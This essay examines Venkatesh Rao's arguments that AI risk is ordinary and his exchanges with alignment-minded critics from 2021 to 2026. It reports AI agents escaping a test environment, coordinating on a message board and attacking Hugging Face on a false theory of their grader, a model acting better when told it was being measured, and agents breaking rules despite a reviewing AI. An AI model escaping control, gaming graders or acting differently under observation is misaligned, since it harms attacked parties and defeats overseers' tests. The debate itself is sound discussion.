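Rao's own comparison with SARS-CoV-2 has the same problem. The virus has no intelligence, yet it spread around the world within months and killed millions of people, even though public health officials knew a great deal about epidemics. If a capable AI would be like that, calling it an ordinary risk is not very reassuring. ukc10014 also thought AI had more in common with COVID-19 than with bridges, because experts may disagree about how serious the danger is while governments need to act together.

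### Would there be a warning shot?

Rao counts nuclear war as an ordinary risk, so the size of a disaster can't separate ordinary risks from special ones. A better distinction is whether people can learn from failures, since testing, repair and regulation all depend on that. ukc10014 argued that people might not be able to do so with AI. There might be no warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable failure that prompts people to correct course, and the first badly misaligned system could be so widely used that people couldn't recover from the damage.

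ukc10014 first calls this "(at least) possible" and in the next sentence writes of a "likely inability to iterate". The post supports the first of these better than the second. Still, there is a good reason to expect trouble with learning from tests. A bridge does not hold up better because an inspector is watching. Claude Fable 5.2 did behave better in peralice's experiment when a line in its instructions mentioned that the task measured behavior. If that pattern is general, engineers can't assume that a system will act in use as it acted in testing, and this assumption underlies much of ordinary safety work.

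But survivable failures do happen. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, organized themselves through a shared message board and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rao wrote about this in August, in a section of his newsletter that he labels AI-assisted. He grants that the attack used familiar techniques and that conventional security had failed. But he thinks this was more than an ordinary security incident, because the agents also divided up work, passed on discoveries and made plans based on a false theory of how they were scored.

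He writes that the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organized themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. He proposes fixing the security mistakes and then giving a large population of agents a safe way to share information. If they organize again, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm." This position is more open than his 2022 answer, which treated every specific concern as a matter for normal risk management.

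How strongly the agents influenced one another is still uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to persuade.

People survived the incident and could investigate it, which counts against the idea that the first serious failure must also be the last. But they may not learn enough from it. ukc10014 noted that a warning shot might lead people to fix the particular fault and leave a larger underlying one. Vaid's experiments include a small example of a sensible safeguard that only partly worked. After a reviewing AI had rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents still broke the rules.

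## Did the two sides engage with each other's actual views?

The exchange about sabotage ended with each side complaining about how the other argued. Rao wrote that LessWrong members generally reduce his kind of position to a throwaway line, and concluded that they were too trapped in their own mental models to take another view of AI seriously. The commenter replied that his objections fit on one line "without loss of precision because they're not actually that deep", and that he cited none of the field's actual claims and seemed never to have spoken to an alignment researcher.

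### The Twitter thread of 2021

Rao had made up his mind about the field well before the essay. In June 2021, he wrote on Twitter, "There is no AI alignment problem." He had followed the discussion for about 15 years and felt he had to restate his skepticism every few years, much as he might remind religious relatives that he doesn't share their faith. His archive of the thread leaves out other people's tweets.

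A few tweets later he qualified the claim, allowing that alignment might have a more practical sense, by which he meant biases in deep learning and the difficulty of explaining what a network does. He considered the technology and the mathematics new, but thought the ethical side involved nothing beyond ordinary risk management. Bias and explainability are different from the problem that Cotra and Ngo and colleagues described a year later, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. He dismissed alignment without discussing that problem.

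Rao also called artificial general intelligence a motte-and-bailey, an argument in which someone makes a bold claim, falls back on a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. He didn't define his use of the term, but he seems to have meant that the modest claims are particular successes, such as a program that wins at Go, and the bold claim is that these successes will add up to general intelligence. He complained that believers accuse skeptics of "moving the goalposts" for refusing to draw that conclusion.

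Rao compared the leap from particular successes to general ability with the belief that better and better airplanes will eventually become a time machine. That describes a bad extrapolation more than a motte-and-bailey, since nobody in the comparison retreats from a bold claim to a safer one, and Rao quotes no one who does. The comparison also assumes that general ability differs from particular successes as time travel differs from flight, which is the point in dispute.

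Rao gave a better argument about the word "general". A universal Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, is general in an exact sense because it can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Rao pointed out that intelligence need not be general just because computation is. He was right, and anyone who believes in general intelligence needs a separate argument for it. But he also doesn't think humans are general intelligences. In that case, a machine could match people at everything they do, including taking power from one another, without being "general".

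### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Most of the thread is about the believers in AI risk. Rao said his essential point was that clever people overestimate the importance of cleverness. In his view, they do unusually well in the present civilization and assume this will last forever. They then imagine evolution heading toward a greater version of themselves, and worry that machines will get there first. "Top dogs always fight imaginary gods," he wrote. He connected this with their interest in living forever. He also made fun of himself, saying that he is good at drawing two-by-two grids but doesn't worry that somebody will discover one that destroys the world.

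Rao's explanation of why people fear AI could be true and AI could still be dangerous. Knowing why people hold a belief helps us decide how far to trust them, so someone who fears AI only because clever people do should take his explanation seriously. But it has no bearing on arguments that readers can check for themselves, such as the argument from search.

A reader who largely agreed with Rao's conclusions made the same distinction in a comment on the 2022 essay. The reader compared imagined superintelligences to the monsters in the *Alien* films, with some human capacities magnified and others, such as empathy, removed. On this view, alignment research looked like a "pretty hilarious" attempt to turn the monsters into house pets. But the reader added that AIs could still be dangerous even if people's picture of them is a projection of their own fears.

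Rao's opponents could be just as careless. One LessWrong commenter attributed skepticism about AI risk to self-deception. Even if that were true of every skeptic, it would not weaken Rao's claims about internet data and computing power.

Rao offered the thread's one piece of evidence about cleverness itself, the "many sad or unimpressive life stories" of people with record IQ scores. He took them to show that intelligence has diminishing returns, and thought that someone who became twice as smart might be disappointed to be less than twice as successful. This is an early version of his saturation claim, but a few famous test-takers are a poor sample, and they all belong to one species. The difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees has mattered much more than the differences among humans.

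Rao could answer that humans owe their position mainly to knowledge built up over generations, which would fit his idea of AI as "Artificial Time". But language models start with a large share of that knowledge, so this answer isn't very reassuring about them.

### Had Rao read the people he criticized?

The complaint that Rao cited no alignment researcher is correct. His 2022 essay discusses philosophers such as Ryle and Nagel but nobody who works on alignment. The 2021 thread mentions Nick Bostrom, a philosopher well known for writing about superintelligence, but only in connection with the idea that the world might be a simulation.

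Rao promised to give the fear of AI "the most generous and substantial interpretation I can manage". He quoted no one who has that fear, which made this hard to do, and in the same passage he wrote that he could not begin to understand such people. He later told the commenters that he had only meant to mark the limits of his interests, not to start a debate. But he had also called other people's fears "strictly nonsensical", which is a claim about their reasoning as well as his interests.

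It is only partly true that Rao attacked a position nobody held. The argument from search does not rest on agency or intelligence, but the commenter who made it added that it was a particularly hard version of the case for AI risk, associated with the most pessimistic people, notably those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Other versions, the commenter wrote, "do rest on something like agency or intelligence". Rao was therefore right that some people's fears depend on such words, although they may define them better than he supposed.

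The sabotage commenter claimed that safety researchers could explain their technical problem in any amount of detail without using the word "intelligence". Two readers asked where they could find such an explanation, and one hoped that it would not replace the word with "an even bigger undefined abstraction". The commenter had already partly replaced it, describing what researchers loosely call intelligence as ability in planning, agency and modeling the world. Researchers can test planning and modeling, but "agency" is about as vague as "intelligence". The paper by Ngo and colleagues comes closer to what the readers wanted, because it defines a goal by how a system chooses its actions.

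The suggestion that Rao had never spoken to an alignment researcher looks doubtful. In *EA Safety*, Rao writes that he became friends with many people in the community, including "many deep insiders". Two of its members, Jacob Falkovich and David Manheim, wrote guest posts for Ribbonfarm.

But he calls these people "friends with footnotes", meaning that he likes and respects them and that both sides can ignore their disagreements. He writes that his differences with the rationalists have remained "largely unlitigated" apart from some friendly trolling. The commenter was probably wrong about whom Rao knew, but had a point that Rao had done little to test his views on people who could have answered him.

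### Had the critics read Rao?

The person who posted Rao's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it deserved "deep reflection and response" but predicted that it wouldn't get them on that forum or on LessWrong. When someone recommended the LessWrong discussion, the poster replied that commenters there merely asserted that Rao's core argument was invalid. The poster also noted that the top-voted commenter admitted to having "kinda skimmed" the essay and apologized for any misreading.

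One person complained that Rao's thesis had received no real replies. Another answered, "Engagement does not require conceding that the other person is right," and then gave a real reply to the thesis by setting out the argument from search.

Some others read Rao more carefully than the poster suggested. Byrnes based his three-part question on the last section of Rao's essay, and ukc10014 answered the essay point by point. On LessWrong, ukc10014 wondered whether this was "too much commentary" but thought it worthwhile because Rao has a wide following among people who write about technology. ukc10014 also offered to rework the reply for a magazine such as *Noema*, since policymakers might read Rao's blog but not LessWrong. In the essay's comments, ukc10014 told Rao's readers that the two sides might be able to overcome their philosophical divide.

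Rao's replies were uneven too. He answered Byrnes at length, and most of the available detail about his saturation claim comes from that answer. He dismissed the detailed sabotage scenario in a few sentences, even though he complained about throwaway lines in the same comment.

### The verdict of history

Rao then withdrew from the debate. He wrote that debating the other side would be about as meaningful as a debate between creationists and evolutionists, and that resolving the disagreement wasn't particularly important. He thought each school of AI could go its own way and people would see later which was right.

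Rao's comparison to creationists and evolutionists is strange because biologists settled the main question in that dispute with evidence, even though the two sides may never persuade each other. Several of Rao's claims can also be tested against evidence, including the ones about internet data and about human ability being near its limit.

The commenter would have liked to leave the matter there but replied that "the other schools of AI are going to kill everyone", so nobody would be around to hear "I told you so". This reply assumes the conclusion that Rao rejected. Still, waiting to see what happens is a poor way to settle this dispute. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to see who was right. If nothing terrible happens, the worriers can say that their precautions worked, and Rao can say that there was never anything special to fear.

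### Rao's change of approach in 2026

By 2026 Rao had stopped ignoring the other side. His newsletter's list of posts shows four essays on AI within eight days that September, including *EA Safety*. In that essay, he recalls that he and the rationalists used to consider each other mostly harmless and easy to ignore. He thinks they still see him as a sort of clown, but he now takes them seriously because they have become "too big and consequential to safely ignore".

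Rao groups rationalists with effective altruists, AI safety researchers, people working on AI governance and parts of the AI industry, and calls the whole group the "EA formation". He grants that most of its stated aims are good, but objects to how it combines very abstract moral reasoning with a strong urge to act on the results. In his view, its members are practiced at saying they are 60% confident instead of 80%, but much worse at doubting the model that produced the number. He thinks they seldom ask, for example, which futures should count or who is entitled to set the priorities.

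This complaint differs from the one Rao made in 2022, that the worriers' key terms were too confused to reason with. He now says the worriers are too sure of their framework and have too much power, but a movement can have both faults and still be right about AI.

The description only loosely fits the people who answered him in 2022. Cotra openly stated the story's assumptions, and ukc10014 conceded some points to Rao. The sabotage commenter had told Rao that people could not simply go their separate ways, because what other schools of AI did would affect everyone. Rao now says much the same about the EA formation.

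In October, Rao's *Cognitive Mercantilism* returned to why people worry about AI. He argues that people in a panic about AI treat intelligence the way mercantilists, the economic thinkers who came before capitalism, treated wealth. Mercantilists saw wealth as a fixed stock of land and gold, so one country's gain was another's loss. He says these people want to hoard intelligence, don't trust ordinary people with it, and expect automation to leave billions of "useless minds". Rao replies that farm machinery didn't leave the world full of useless mouths. He says he can barely keep a houseplant alive but eats better than any early modern peasant, and that people may likewise come to enjoy far more intelligence than they produce.

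That is a reasonable answer to someone who fears becoming useless. It doesn't help with the fear Byrnes raised, since a person can believe that intelligence is unlimited and should be available to everyone while still worrying about a machine that resists control.

On policy, Rao has moved closer to some of the people he criticizes. Reece (2026) reports in *Pacing the frontier* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, which discusses a letter making a similar appeal, takes pacing to mean somehow slowing progress toward fully automated AI research. The day after Reece's post, Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

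An accelerationist wants technology to advance faster, so the subtitle recommends going slowly as a way to get there sooner. Someone can support pacing for that reason and still consider every danger of AI ordinary, just as a builder may slow down to avoid redoing work.

### Has he changed his mind about special risk?

Rao's most direct engagement with a safety writer is *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* (August 2026), his essay about the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is AI-assisted, so the wording may not all be his. The Mitty effect is named after a James Thurber character who turns everyday events into heroic daydreams. Rao uses the term for cases where a real cue sets off a familiar story and people then mistake details from the story for evidence.

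He accuses Zvi Mowshowitz of doing this with rationalist theory. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will all seek useful means such as money or access. The agents did try to gain abilities they could reuse, but Rao thinks Mowshowitz fits such observations too readily into a theory he already held. The agents also wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found their answers. Rao warns that if an interpreter excuses this mistake because a well-designed grader would have checked, the agents' guesses count as support for the theory whether they are right or wrong.

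This is much closer to what his critics had asked for in 2022. Rao names an opponent, quotes him and identifies a specific fault in his reasoning. He also writes that many of Mowshowitz's comparisons are legitimate, and that the fault "does not show the rationalist framework is wrong". He asks the rationalists what observations would count against their explanation, and asks the same of those who see only a security failure.

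Other skeptics conceded less than Rao did to people worried about AI risk. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argued that the lesson of the breach was about self-serving hype, not AI going rogue. Rao thinks something new did happen, because short-lived agents left records that later agents could interpret and build on, which gave the agents "something resembling history".

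He also judges the agents by how they planned and organized themselves, without first settling whether they experience anything. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board, and Rao notes that this doesn't prove it felt excitement. In 2022 he had said that AI warranted special fear only if it had experiences. Here he finds the agents' behavior worth studying either way, which is the approach his critics had wanted him to take.

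But he has not withdrawn the 2022 argument in any of these essays, and he still rejects the idea of general intelligence. In the subtitle of a May 2026 essay, *Commodity Intelligence*, he blames the appeal of "general intelligence" on "a costly category error", according to the listing on RSS Parrot, a service that relays posts from his newsletter.
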